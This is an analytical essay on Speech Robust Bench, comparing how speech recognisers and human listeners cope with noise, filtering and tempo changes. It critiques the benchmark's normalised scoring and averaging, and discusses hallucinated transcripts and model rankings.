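The evidence is best for noise. Lippmann cites two studies from the 1960s in which listeners got under 2% of the words in sentences wrong at SNRs between 0 and 10 dB, in noise with the same balance of frequencies as speech. Hearing researchers often measure the speech reception threshold, the SNR at which people get half the words right. In *Syllable-rate-adjusted-modulation (SRAM) predicts clear and conversational speech intelligibility*, the threshold was −5.2 dB for a woman's conversational speech and −6.3 dB for a man's. When the speakers talked clearly, the thresholds fell to −9.1 and −8.5 dB. The benchmark's 0 dB is therefore at least 5 dB easier than these listeners' thresholds.

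*Speech Recognition Front End Without Information Loss* (2013) puts the SNR at which noise starts to affect people at −2 dB. That looks too optimistic for everyday noise. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) tested listeners on speech with background noise from WHAM!, one of the collections in Speech Robust Bench, at SNRs from −2.5 to 10 dB. The listeners got 14.4% of the words wrong, compared with 4.9% on clean recordings.

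People also cope well with fast playback. In *Non linear time compression of clear and normal speech at high rates* (2019), listeners misheard less than 5% of words at double rate when the speakers had talked as if to someone with a hearing impairment, and ordinary speech was even easier. At triple rate, the error rate was 28% even for the easiest style. Time compression normally doesn't change pitch, so these results apply better to the benchmark's tempo changes than to its speed changes.

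Any large rise in errors on slowed speech is probably due to a weakness in the recogniser. In *AIx Speed*, Kawamura and Rekimoto (2023) asked 140 Americans to transcribe LibriSpeech sentences at between half and double speed, and gave the same task to a Wav2Vec 2.0 model. Slowing the speech down hardly affected the people, but the model made more errors. Speeding it up increased errors for both, and the model's errors had a correlation of 0.9977 with people's. Kawamura and Rekimoto took this as evidence that a recogniser can stand in for a human listener. But the correlation covers only a few speeds, and it shows that errors rose in the same pattern, not that people and the model made equally many.

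It is more doubtful that a listener could follow the filtered speech. The filters cut off sharply, removing almost everything beyond the limit. Speech below 500 Hz keeps its melody, its rhythm and the lowest resonances of some vowels, but loses nearly all of consonants such as "s", "f" and "t". Researchers often use a similar filter, at about 400 Hz, to let people hear the melody of speech without understanding the words.

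The Speech Intelligibility Index, a US standard, allows a rough comparison of the three settings that remove frequencies. It gives each frequency band a weight for how much it contributes to understanding, and the weights add up to 1. For average speech, the bands below 500 Hz have a combined weight of about 0.13, those below 1,000 Hz about 0.34, and those from 3,000 to 8,000 Hz about 0.24. These weights are not the share of words a listener would understand, since context often lets people follow a simple sentence when only a third of the total weight remains. Names and isolated words are much harder to make out. If only the frequencies below 500 Hz remain, most listeners would probably miss most of an unfamiliar audiobook, so a WER of 80% might not indicate a fault in the recogniser.

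### People and recognisers on the same recordings

Recognisers in the 1990s were clearly at fault for their errors in noise, because people made far fewer. Lippmann reports an experiment in which twelve people transcribed 113 of the Wall Street Journal sentences from DARPA's 1994 car-noise test. At 10 dB they got about 1% of the words wrong, roughly the same as in quiet, while a good recogniser got 12.8% wrong even after adapting to the noise. The listeners could replay the sentences, and the researchers corrected spellings such as "Fanny May" for "Fannie Mae", but this help is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

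The gap was even larger in an experiment with spoken digits at 0 dB. Two listeners got less than 1% of the digits wrong, while the best recogniser got 40% wrong.

Some recent recognisers transcribe speech more accurately than people. De Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe recordings averaging 11 seconds, and let them pause and replay the audio. The table gives the percentage of words transcribed correctly, which is 100 minus the WER.

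| | Clean | Noisy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 95.1% | 85.6% | 9.5 |
| **Parakeet TDT v2** | 97.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 |
| **Whisper Large v3 Turbo** | 98.1% | 94.1% | 4.0 |
| **Wav2Vec 2.0 Large** | 96.1% | 70.2% | 25.9 |
| **QuartzNet** | 94.6% | 58.2% | 36.4 |

On clean speech, the four recognisers were within 3.5 points of each other. In noise, Parakeet and Whisper outperformed the listeners, and the two CTC models, Wav2Vec and QuartzNet, did much worse. The listeners are a useful reference for the CTC models because their results show that most of the words these models missed were recoverable.

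Parakeet's result shows the limits of a human reference. If people can reliably make out a word, the recording must contain enough information to recover it. But that information may also be there when they miss a word, because listeners get distracted, forget the start of a long recording and make typing errors. Lippmann notes that a majority vote among three listeners sometimes halves the error rate, so a group is a better guide to what is recoverable than the average listener.

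People and machines also have difficulty with different recordings. De Oliveira and colleagues ran the noisy recordings through several noise-removal programs. One, NCSN++M, raised Wav2Vec's accuracy from 70.2% to 81.1% but lowered the listeners' from 85.6% to 81.2%.

The kind of noise also affects how models compare with listeners. *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines* (Patman and Chodroff, 2024) tested native British English listeners, Wav2Vec 2.0 and Whisper on recordings of speakers with and without face masks. The largest Whisper model beat the listeners in steady, speech-shaped noise but only matched them in pub noise, according to the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. The listeners beat all the other models.

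Listeners and Whisper can have similar error rates but make different kinds of mistake. When the listeners couldn't make out part of a sentence, they tended to write down a fragment. Whisper more often produced a complete, grammatical sentence, filling the gaps with completely wrong information. *Automatic recognition of second language speech in noise* (2024) describes a similar difference. Whisper was at least as accurate as people on non-native English speech, but its transcripts differed substantially from the human ones, especially at low SNRs. A fluent transcript from Whisper is therefore poor evidence that the words were audible.

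People still have an advantage on some material. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), 29 people generally did better than Google's recogniser and Whisper at identifying New Jersey licence plates. Speech compression and bursts of transmission errors had degraded the audio, and Speech Robust Bench includes neither. A licence plate also gives a model little context for guessing a missing letter. But the lack of context can't be the whole explanation, because Whisper did well on Patman and Chodroff's sentences, which were also hard to predict.

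A recogniser can look poor or excellent depending on which listeners it is compared with. Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, tested people and Whisper on Arabic sentences in the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. At −10 dB, ten blind listeners got 85% of the words right, 20 sighted listeners with normal hearing 60%, Whisper 55%, and ten people with hearing loss 25% without their hearing aids. The exact figures need some caution, because Aldholmi also gives the sighted listeners' error rates at −10 dB for two equally large groups of sentences as 32% and 18%, which average 25%, not the overall 40%.

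### When people recover and machines don't

In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) ran recognisers that predate Whisper through classic listening experiments and compared the results with those of people in the original studies. Many of the patterns matched. For example, people still understand speech perfectly when it is cut into slices of 5 to 50 milliseconds and each slice is reversed, and the recognisers also withstood reversal at about this scale.

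The results were very different for "repackaged" speech, which is compressed in time, cut into short pieces and spaced out with silence. Compressing speech by a factor of nearly three makes it hard to understand. People understand it much better once the silences restore its original length, even though the pieces still play just as fast. Every recogniser did steadily worse as the silences grew.

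The human results show that the words were still recoverable from the audio, so missing information does not explain the recognisers' failures. Adolfi and colleagues concluded that the recognisers lack some mechanism that people have, and that more training would not fix this. Other evidence suggests that training can fix at least some differences of this kind. Magaro (2024), in *Optimization under ecological realism reproduces signatures of human speech perception*, tested one network on a large set of speech manipulations and found that it matched people fairly well overall. Training it on those manipulations largely removed the remaining discrepancies.

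### Setting the levels

A benchmark can define its severity levels by physical quantities, as Speech Robust Bench does with decibels, hertz and playback speed. Any laboratory can then reproduce the levels without recruiting listeners and use them to compare recognisers, for example by measuring how many errors each one adds when the SNR falls from 10 to 0 dB. If one recogniser has a WER of 30% at some level and another has 70%, the recordings contain enough information to reach 30%, at least if the better recogniser did not train on them.

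But a physical level doesn't show how much of the remaining 30% was avoidable. It also doesn't allow comparisons between perturbations, as Saxena and colleagues found with images. Double tempo and a 500 Hz low-pass filter are both level 4, but people easily follow speech at double tempo and probably can't follow it through the filter. A recogniser that does worse with the filter may therefore have no particular weakness to filtering.

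The alternative is to measure human performance and set the levels accordingly, or at least to report it next to the machine's, as the makers of the image benchmark LAION-C did. Level 1 of every perturbation might be the setting at which listeners get 95% of the words right, and level 4 the setting at which they get 70% right. Testers could then compare a recogniser's weaknesses across perturbations. They could also subtract people's WER degradation (WERD) from the machine's on the same recordings:

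$$\text{Excess} = \text{WERD}^{\text{machine}} - \text{WERD}^{\text{people}}$$

In de Oliveira and colleagues' test, Wav2Vec has an excess of 25.9 − 9.5 = 16.4 points, so noise harmed it much more than it harmed people. Parakeet has an excess of −7.5 points, which means noise harmed it less than it harmed people.

Testers can also compare thresholds. In *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*, Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) used the speech reception threshold to measure the gap between Whisper and human listeners in German and English. If a recogniser reaches 50% at −2 dB and people reach it at −6 dB, the recogniser needs speech that is 4 dB stronger relative to the noise. Comparing thresholds avoids relying on a single fixed level, which may be too easy for one side and too hard for the other. *Model-Guided Design of Low-Context Speech Probes for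 Cochlear Synaptopathy* (2026), for example, tested people at their individual 50% thresholds, about 16 dB below the SNR used for its computer model.

Perturbation levels based on human listening results are expensive to set and less exact, and they apply only to the listeners, sentences and procedure that produced them. *Employing Deep Learning Model to Evaluate Speech Information in Acoustic Simulations* reports that Whisper's scores were hard to compare with published human ones because the studies differed in sentences, noise and the amount of practice. Human results for separate perturbations also don't predict the effect of combining them. In the synaptopathy study, time compression lowered listeners' accuracy by 2.1 points in quiet, which was not statistically significant, but by 11.7 points in noise.

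A cheaper substitute is software that predicts how people would rate the sound, and Shah and colleagues use two such programs to adjust their averages for difficulty. But speech can sound terrible and still be easy to understand. On the benchmark's scale, the predicted damage is 98.7 for the strongest tremolo, which dips to silence 20 times a second, and 78.0 for the 500 Hz low-pass filter. Yet Adolfi and colleagues cite a 1950 experiment in which people understood speech well even when silence replaced a large part of it, in slices of 10 to 100 milliseconds. Listeners could probably follow the tremolo recording much better than the filtered one, although its predicted quality is worse.

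## How should errors be combined into one robustness score?

Speech Robust Bench produces more than 100 word error rates for each recogniser, but most readers want a single number. ImageNet-C has the same problem with its 75 error rates. Both benchmarks adjust each result for the difficulty of the condition, then average the results. ImageNet-C measures difficulty by the errors of a reference classifier, AlexNet, while Speech Robust Bench uses software that predicts how bad a recording would sound to a listener.

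### All errors or only the extra ones

Shah and colleagues base their robustness scores on word error rate degradation (WERD). Unlike the word error rate (WER), WERD leaves out the errors that the recogniser also makes on clean speech, much as the relative version of ImageNet-C's score does.

WER and WERD can rank two systems in opposite orders. On accented English, Meta's multilingual model MMS had a WERD of 18.1 points and the large version of Wav2Vec 2.0 had 20.0, so MMS looks slightly more robust by WERD. But MMS got 15.4% of the words wrong on clean audiobooks, compared with 3.0% for Wav2Vec, so its WER on the accented clips was also higher, at 33.5% compared with 23.0%. Wav2Vec is therefore the better choice for anyone who has to read the transcripts. WERD is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much accents harm a particular model.

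Plain WERD is enough when a benchmark has only one kind of perturbation. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) added the reverberation of real rooms to LibriSpeech recordings and tested five Whisper models on 1,600 samples. WER rose by 0.12 to 1.07 percentage points, depending on the model. These increases are easy to compare because they all measure the effect of reverberation.

A plain average over very different conditions mostly reflects the hardest ones. Whisper large-v2 had a WERD of 3.7 points on accented English and 48.6 points on distant recordings of dinner parties. If its WERD on accented English doubled, the average of the two would rise by only 7%.

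### Dividing by predicted sound quality

To balance the conditions, Shah and colleagues divide each WERD by an estimate of how much the condition damages the sound, which gives the normalised WER degradation (NWERD). An extra error counts for more if the recording still sounds good, because such a recording should be easier to recognise.

The estimate comes from two programs. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), a telephone industry standard, compares the altered recording with the clean original. It adjusts them to the same loudness, lines them up in time, and estimates how loud each frequency band would sound to a listener from moment to moment. It then converts the differences into a predicted listener rating. DNSMOS, the neural network that Shah and colleagues also used to select clean accented clips, predicts a rating from the altered recording alone.

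Shah and colleagues multiply the ratings by −1, so that higher numbers mean worse sound, and rescale them to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. If d is a reversed rating, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all such ratings, the quality score is

$$q = 50 + 25\,\frac{d - \mu}{\sigma}$$

For artificial perturbations, they combine the PESQ and DNSMOS scores into an average. Real recordings have only a DNSMOS score, because there is no clean original for PESQ to use. The normalised degradation is then

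$$\text{NWERD} = 100 \times \frac{\text{WERD}}{q}$$

The paper doesn't mention the factor of 100, but its results fit this formula. On accented Spanish, Nvidia's Canary has a WERD of 205.0 points and the recordings have a quality score of 29.3, so the formula gives an NWERD of about 700. The paper reports 699.9. It also describes this figure as 700%, although the figure is no longer a percentage of the words.

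Dividing WER by the quality score has a large effect. In the published paper, the mildest treble boost has a quality score of 12.4 and the strongest white noise has one of 82.7, so a 10-point increase in WER counts as 81 with the treble boost and 12 with the noise. In Shah and colleagues' December 2024 draft, the scores were 11.6 and 100.9, and the same increase counted as 86 and 10.

The published score for the strongest white noise is probably wrong. Across the four noise levels, the scores rise from 53.2 to 76.6 and 91.7, then fall to 82.7, even though the last level has ten times as much noise power as the third. The drop comes from PESQ, whose score at the last level was 86.1 in the draft and 66.0 in the published version.

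### A reference recogniser instead

Speech researchers could also copy ImageNet-C more closely by dividing a model's errors by those of a reference recogniser. The table does this for Whisper large-v2 on the benchmark's real English recordings, using the smallest Wav2Vec 2.0 model in place of AlexNet. The last column is Whisper's WERD as a percentage of Wav2Vec's.

| | WERD | Quality score | NWERD | Share of Wav2Vec's WERD |
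|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accents** | 3.7 | 33.1 | 11.2 | 15% |
| **Meetings, close microphone** | 15.9 | 37.3 | 42.6 | 48% |
| **Meetings, distant microphone** | 29.3 | 85.9 | 34.1 | 44% |
| **Dinner parties, close microphone** | 21.6 | 80.1 | 27.0 | 33% |
| **Dinner parties, distant microphone** | 48.6 | 102.2 | 47.6 | 55% |

The five sets are in the same order in the last two columns, so DNSMOS seems to be a reasonable guide to difficulty for these recordings. In both columns, Whisper also scores worse on close recordings of meetings than on distant ones, although the distant microphone caused almost twice as many extra errors. This makes sense for scores relative to expected difficulty, since Whisper handles distant microphones better than Wav2Vec does. But the WERD is more useful for deciding where to put a microphone.

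If the reference recogniser barely loses accuracy under a mild perturbation, dividing by that small loss inflates the score, as happened with AlexNet and JPEG compression. ImageNet-C reduces this risk by summing the errors over all severity levels before dividing. A reference recogniser may also have peculiar weaknesses, and a condition it handles unusually badly would then look harder than it is.

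AlexNet's error rates do have one clear advantage over the quality scores, a meaningful zero. An error rate of 40% means twice as many errors as 20%, but a quality score of 40 doesn't mean twice as much damage as 20. Shah and colleagues placed zero two standard deviations below the mean, and other choices would have been just as reasonable. If they had set the mean at 100 instead of 50 and kept the same standard deviation, mild treble boost would score 62.4 and strong white noise 132.7. An error with the treble boost would then count 2.1 times as much as one in the noise, instead of 6.7 times.

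Scores near zero also make the division unstable. The PESQ score for the mildest treble boost is only 2.1, so if Shah and colleagues had used PESQ alone, a 10-point increase in WER would have counted as 476.

The scores also depend on which recordings the researchers include, because that choice affects the mean and standard deviation. Most scores rose by about one point between the draft and the published paper. One point is a small change for a score of 80, but the score for mild treble boost rose by 7%.

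### Where the quality estimates go wrong

PESQ is a poor choice for changes of pitch, speed or tempo. It can correct for a delay between two recordings, but when one recording runs slower than the other, PESQ soon compares different sounds. Raising the pitch moves every harmonic to a new frequency, which PESQ counts as damage. Speech raised by a quarter of an octave scores 85.9, slightly worse than speech in equally strong WHAM! background noise (85.4). PESQ also barely distinguishes the severity levels. Speech raised by a full octave scores 86.4, and the scores for slower playback are all between 85.9 and 86.3.

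DNSMOS gives more plausible results for these perturbations. For speech slowed to three quarters of its normal tempo, the DNSMOS score is 23.0, almost the same as for clean speech (23.1), but the PESQ score is 84.7 and the combined score is 52.6. An extra error on this slowed speech therefore counts less than half as much as it would with DNSMOS alone. Yet Kawamura and Rekimoto found that slowing speech hardly affects people, so these errors should be among the easiest to avoid. Changes of pitch, speed and tempo make up six of the benchmark's 25 graded alterations.

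Using DNSMOS alone for real recordings creates another inconsistency. Clean speech has a quality score of 23.1, which is worse than the combined scores for the mildest treble boost (12.4), resampling (14.9) and phaser (15.6). This happens because low PESQ scores bring down the averages for these mild changes, and clean speech has no PESQ score.

For echo, the score falls when it should rise, from 54.9 at level 1 to 51.4 at level 4 (54.1 to 50.6 in the draft). As a result, the benchmark gives errors at its hardest level slightly more weight (about 7%) than errors at level 1. The cause may be the levels rather than the quality estimate, since a longer delay doesn't make the echo louder.

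Even a perfect prediction of listeners' ratings would not give a fixed measure of quality. According to a draft test plan for speech codecs from the IETF, an internet standards body, ratings made without a reference recording depend on the other samples in the same listening test. People who have just heard terrible recordings may rate a mediocre one as good.

Shah and colleagues do not divide the results for adversarial attacks, because each recogniser faces different audio and would have a different divisor. The averages for attacks and for ordinary perturbations are therefore on different scales.

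### What the averages hide

Shah and colleagues calculate the main English score by averaging the results within each of nine categories and then averaging the category scores. White noise is the only alteration in its category, so it has the same weight as all 11 special effects together. Social recordings count as two categories, one for close microphones and one for distant microphones.

Whisper large-v2 had the best English average, 13.0. The two social categories account for about 65% of its total (40.9 and 34.9 out of 117.4), and without them its average would be 5.9. Whisper's English score therefore mostly measures how much worse it does on meetings and dinner parties than on audiobooks. The ranking is more reliable than the score, because the best five models stay in the same order without these categories.

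In Spanish, a single category changes the models' ranking. The table shows each model's published average over seven categories and two recalculations from the same results.

| | Average | Average without accents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whisper large-v2** | 11.9 | 12.8 | 9.2 |
| **MMS** | 33.8 | 35.1 | 32.7 |
| **Wav2Vec large, Spanish** | 49.7 | 52.7 | 31.8 |
| **Whisper base** | 67.2 | 68.1 | 60.4 |
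| **Wav2Vec base, Spanish** | 69.4 | 73.4 | 55.9 |
| **Canary** | 120.3 | 23.7 | 28.6 |

Canary has the worst average of the six models but the second best when accents are excluded, because accented speech accounts for 83% of its total. Shah and colleagues recognise that the average is misleading here, and describe Canary as quite robust to all the other kinds of ordinary perturbation.

### When a few recordings ruin the average

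A classifier's error rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how much one corruption can raise the average, but insertions can push WER far above 100%. Shah and colleagues also calculate WER by dividing the total errors across all recordings by the total number of reference words, so one very long wrong transcript can outweigh hundreds of good ones.

Suppose a test has 100 recordings of ten words each. A recogniser makes one error in each of 99 recordings, but in the last it gets stuck in a loop and inserts 2,000 words. The total is 2,099 errors in 1,000 words, a WER of 210%. Without that one recording, the WER is 10%.

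Shah and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened to Canary in Spanish, but a related model is known to have the problem. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers on 3,611 difficult recordings from company earnings calls. Canary-1B-Flash, a smaller version of Canary, had a WER of 110.5%, twice the average of the seven. It invented text about as often as the others, but it was the most likely to repeat a word or phrase over and over, which happened in 3.1% of its transcripts compared with an average of 1.1%. The researchers removed such repetitions before measuring how much the recognisers disagreed, so that loops would not dominate the result.

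Researchers could limit the influence of loops by, for example, taking the median of the seven categories, which puts Canary second. But Canary's median would stay at 28.6 even if its accent result were ten times worse, so the median is a poor guide for a company with customers throughout the Spanish-speaking world.

Another option is to cap WER at 100%. If Shah and colleagues capped only Canary's result on accented Spanish, Canary's average would fall from 120.3 to about 67.5, roughly level with Whisper base. Capping each recording's WER separately works better against rare loops. In the invented example, this lowers the overall WER from 210% to 10.9%, while a recogniser that failed on every recording would still have a WER of 100%.

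Researchers can also use a measure with a built-in limit. De Oliveira and colleagues cite a 2004 paper that proposed the match error rate, which includes the number of correct words (H) in the calculation:

$$\text{MER} = \frac{S + D + I}{H + S + D + I}$$

The earlier "call home" example, with two correct words and five insertions, has a WER of 250% but a match error rate of 5/7, or 71%.

Confidence intervals would show when a result depends on a few recordings. A common method is the bootstrap, in which a program draws 100 recordings at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and calculates the WER. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In the example, about 37% of the draws leave out the recording with the loop and give a WER of 10%. Others include it several times, so the interval runs from 10% to about 610%.

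With real test sets, drawing whole speakers is better than drawing single recordings, because a speaker who is difficult in one recording is usually difficult in the others. The clean Spanish set has 2,385 recordings but only 20 readers, so the uncertainty may be much larger than if the recordings were independent.

No single score can replace the separate results, which Shah and colleagues also publish. A useful report would give the clean WER and the WERD for each perturbation at each level, with an interval for each figure. Readers could then weight the results for their own purposes.

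### Text that nobody spoke

WER gives every word the same weight, so words in an invented statement count no more than harmless fillers. Suppose a doctor dictates "the patient has no pain in her left knee today". One recogniser outputs "the patients has no pane in her left me today". Another gets every word right but adds "and takes morphine". Both make three errors in ten words, a WER of 30%, but the second transcript could be dangerous, and a reader would see no sign of the error.

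Researchers call such inventions hallucinations. HALAS defines them as text with "no phonetic correspondence" to the recording. By this definition, the morphine is a hallucination, but "pane" is an ordinary mistake because it sounds like "pain".

The easiest way to measure invented text is to test a recogniser on recordings without speech. The correct transcript is empty, so any text in the output is invented. WER is undefined for these recordings because it divides by the number of reference words, which is zero. *AURA* (2026) instead reports the share of recordings for which the recogniser produces any text, both with and without counting stray punctuation.

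*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. The text was often an acknowledgement, a phrase typical of subtitles or an imitation of an animal noise. Every recording in Speech Robust Bench contains speech, so the benchmark can't detect this fault.

Invented content is much rarer when someone is speaking. The same paper cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found it in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts. About 38% of those cases contained something potentially harmful or misleading. Invented content was more common in recordings with long pauses. At a rate of 1%, a hospital with 10,000 recordings would have about 100 transcripts with invented content, but the average WER would barely change.

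For recordings that contain speech, someone has to decide which words were invented. For HALAS, two annotators listened to each recording and marked the invented words in all seven transcripts, and a third settled disagreements. Depending on the recogniser, between 21% and 44% of transcripts contained invented words. These rates are far higher than in normal use because Barański and colleagues chose recordings on which the recognisers disagreed. They also used natural recordings without adding noise, so the results don't show how the rate changes as the sound gets worse.

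HALAS shows that WER is a weak guide to inventions. Some inventions occurred in transcripts with a WER of only 6.25%, or one error in 16 words. Models also ranked differently by WER than by rate of inventions. CrisperWhisper, a modified version of Whisper, had the lowest rate of inventions (21.4%) but a WER of 41.1%. Whisper large-v3 had a slightly higher rate of inventions (23.8%) but a much lower WER (31.5%).

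Many inventions are short and ordinary. On average, a recogniser's ten most common inventions, such as "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of its inventions. But even for the recognisers with the mildest errors, a language model classified more than a quarter of the inventions as seriously distorting the meaning.

*WildASR*, a benchmark introduced in *Back to Basics* (2026), uses real speech in four languages and includes difficult acoustic conditions, different groups of speakers and unusual language. It also measures hallucinations, which are transcribed words that nobody spoke. According to Voice AI Space, it uses the language model GPT-4o mini to identify them and calculates a hallucination error rate.

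This makes testing at scale affordable, but the judge may be unreliable. Barański and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on Whisper large-v3's transcripts and gave it the correct text for comparison. Annotators had marked an invention in only 30% of the transcripts it flagged, and it missed 37% of the transcripts in which they had marked one. *WildASR* uses different instructions and recordings, so its judge may do better, but human listeners should check a sample in each condition.

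Long outputs can inflate a hallucination rate, just as they can inflate WER. *Robust Assamese Speech Recognition through Controlled Fine-Tuning of Whisper Models* (2026) notes this problem with its own rate, which divides the number of unsupported words by the length of the reference. The share of transcripts with at least one hallucination can't exceed 100%, because each transcript counts only once, even if the model gets stuck repeating a phrase.

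Some warning signs can be detected without a correct transcript. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tests several, including repeated five-word phrases, too many characters per second of audio, and text that poorly matches the timing of the sound. Checking for repetition is a good way to find loops, but it would miss an error like the one involving the patient's morphine.

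## Which speech recognisers hold up, and under which perturbations?

Whisper large-v2, which OpenAI released in 2022, was the most robust English recogniser in Speech Robust Bench, although it ranked only tenth on the Open ASR Leaderboard at the time. Nvidia's Canary-1B, which led that leaderboard, came fifth in Speech Robust Bench. Shah and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their ranking is little help for choosing a recogniser now, but the detailed results still show how differently models can fail.

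The table gives the normalised WER degradation (NWERD) of nine English models. NWERD is the rise in WER divided by the predicted damage to the sound, so lower is better. The average also covers white noise, synthetic voices, meetings and dinner parties.

| | Clean WER | Average NWERD | Background noise | Echo and rooms | Special effects | Filters, volume, resampling | Accents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
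| **Whisper large-v2** | 8.0% | 13.0 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| **Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B** | 5.9% | 15.0 | 4.2 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| **Whisper medium** | 7.9% | 15.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 27.8 | 12.4 |
| **Parakeet CTC 1.1B** | 6.0% | 15.9 | 4.2 | 13.5 | 9.6 | 10.3 | 16.9 |
| **Canary-1B** | 6.0% | 17.5 | 4.4 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 18.2 | 13.9 |
| **Wav2Vec 2.0 large, self-trained** | 7.7% | 33.5 | 13.1 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 30.7 | 41.0 |
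| **HuBERT XL** | 8.4% | 33.5 | 15.5 | 26.4 | 20.8 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| **Whisper base** | 9.6% | 33.6 | 8.7 | 17.9 | 22.5 | 88.8 | 30.1 |
| **Wav2Vec 2.0 large** | 9.7% | 42.4 | 19.0 | 37.3 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 60.6 |

HuBERT, like Wav2Vec, first learns from audio without transcripts and then from a smaller amount with transcripts. All nine models have error rates on clean speech within four points of each other, but the worst average NWERD is more than three times the best.

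### Where Canary lost its lead

Canary was nearly as robust as Whisper to background noise and slightly more robust to white noise (2.7 against 2.9), so noise was not the reason for its fall. Special effects and echo account for 57% of the gap between the two averages. Shah and colleagues found that, within these groups, Canary was much more sensitive than Whisper to echo, real room impulse responses, and changes of speed and pitch.

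One suggested explanation for Whisper's advantage is its training data. OpenAI altered the training audio only with SpecAugment, which hides random stretches of time and bands of frequency. Whisper must therefore have learned to cope with echo and effects from the recordings themselves, which may have included film soundtracks, music and speech in many kinds of rooms. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI has not published the data, so other researchers can't check it.

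Shah and colleagues also take the reversal as evidence that their benchmark is more rigorous than the leaderboard. But the leaderboard ranks models by all their errors, and Speech Robust Bench by the extra ones, so the two could disagree even on identical recordings. Adding the extra errors back to the clean ones gives these word error rates on LibriSpeech:

| | Clean | Background noise | Special effects | Echo and rooms | Filters, volume, resampling |
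|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whisper large-v2** | 3.9% | 5.9% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| **Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B** | 1.6% | 4.2% | 5.3% | 9.6% | 6.7% |
| **Canary-1B** | 1.7% | 4.7% | 14.4% | 11.0% | 14.0% |

(The paper labels its detailed results as normalised, but the values match plain WER degradation.)

By this measure Parakeet is the best of the three everywhere except in echo, and Canary beats Whisper in background noise. Part of Whisper's clean error rate is probably due to how it writes numbers, which the scoring program doesn't standardise. If so, the comparison in noise and special effects is closer than it looks in the table, and Whisper's lead in echo is larger. Either way, Canary is weak against echo and effects, and Whisper would have been the better choice for transcribing lectures in large halls.

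### Model size and training data

Whisper provides the best evidence that size helps, because OpenAI trained five sizes on the same 680,000 hours of speech. This table shows how much WER rose on LibriSpeech, averaged over six groups of perturbations:

| | Tiny | Base | Small | Medium | Large-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Parameters (millions)** | 39 | 74 | 244 | 769 | 1,550 |
| **Average rise in WER (points)** | 26.2 | 19.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 | 3.5 |

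Shah and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to be more robust than smaller ones, even if the smaller ones have much more training data. They plotted the WERD of all their models against the number of parameters and against the hours of training audio, and fitted a line to each plot. WERD fell clearly with the number of parameters but only slightly with the amount of training audio.

The plot against hours of training data is weak evidence about the effect of data, because its line partly reflects how fragile tiny models are. In the paper's list of training data, every English model with more than 85,000 hours is a version of Whisper, and most of these versions are small.

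Results are more mixed among models that differ in only one respect. HuBERT XL has three times as many parameters as HuBERT large and was trained on the same 60,000 hours of audio, but it was less robust. Its WER rose by 13.2 points on the perturbed audiobooks and 16.0 on the TED talks, compared with 10.6 and 14.0 for the smaller model.

Wav2Vec 2.0 held up better with a larger model and with more training data. With 960 hours of training audio, the base model's WER rose by 23.8 points on the audiobooks and the large model's by 18.9. When the large model was trained on 63,000 hours, its WER rose by 13.6 points. Tripling the model's size therefore reduced the rise by 4.9 points, and using about 65 times as much audio reduced it by another 5.3. These figures don't show whether size or data matters more, because parameters and hours of audio can't be measured on the same scale.

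Some comparisons between families contradict the claim. Whisper small was slightly more robust on the audiobooks than Meta's MMS (9.2 points against 10.1), with a quarter of the parameters and 12 times the training data. Whisper base did slightly worse than Wav2Vec large, which is four times its size but was trained on 960 hours. This seems to support the claim, but the gap came entirely from filters, volume changes and resampling, which raised Whisper base's WER by 63.6 points. In the other five groups, its WER rose by an average of 11.1 points, against 17.8 for Wav2Vec large.

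The models' hours of training audio also aren't directly comparable, because Whisper's 680,000 hours came with transcripts, while most of the audio used to train the larger Wav2Vec and HuBERT models did not.

Model design seems to matter less. Shah and colleagues report that transducers (RNN-T) did better on ordinary perturbations than CTC and sequence-to-sequence models. Nvidia's Parakeet comes in both RNN-T and CTC versions, which allows a fairer comparison. At 1.1 billion parameters, the RNN-T version had a smaller rise than the CTC version on audiobooks (4.0 points against 5.4) but a larger one on distant recordings of meetings (35.9 against 31.6). Of two models from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain, the transducer was slightly less robust on audiobooks than the one with an ordinary decoder. The transducers' good average may come more from Nvidia's training than from the design.

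### Attacks change the ranking

The Wav2Vec and HuBERT models had some of the worst results under ordinary perturbations, but attacks tailored to each recording harmed them least on average. Shah and colleagues conclude that Wav2Vec models are the most robust to attack. The individual results, given here as percentage-point increases in WER, support a much narrower conclusion.

| | Tailored attack, audiobooks | Tailored attack, TED talks | One sound for all recordings |
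|---|---|---|---|
| **Wav2Vec 2.0 large** | 44.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| **HuBERT XL** | 54.4 | 19.1 | 13.9 |
| **Whisper large-v2** | 43.6 | 63.6 | 6.2 |
| **Whisper base** | 96.7 | 80.3 | 2.7 |

On audiobooks, the tailored attack degraded Whisper large-v2 and Wav2Vec large about equally. Wav2Vec's advantage over Whisper comes entirely from the TED talks. The paper notes that the results differ between the two sets of recordings but doesn't explain why. Canary's published figure of 61.7 points comes from audiobooks alone, so comparing it with Wav2Vec's average over both sets makes Canary look worse than it should.

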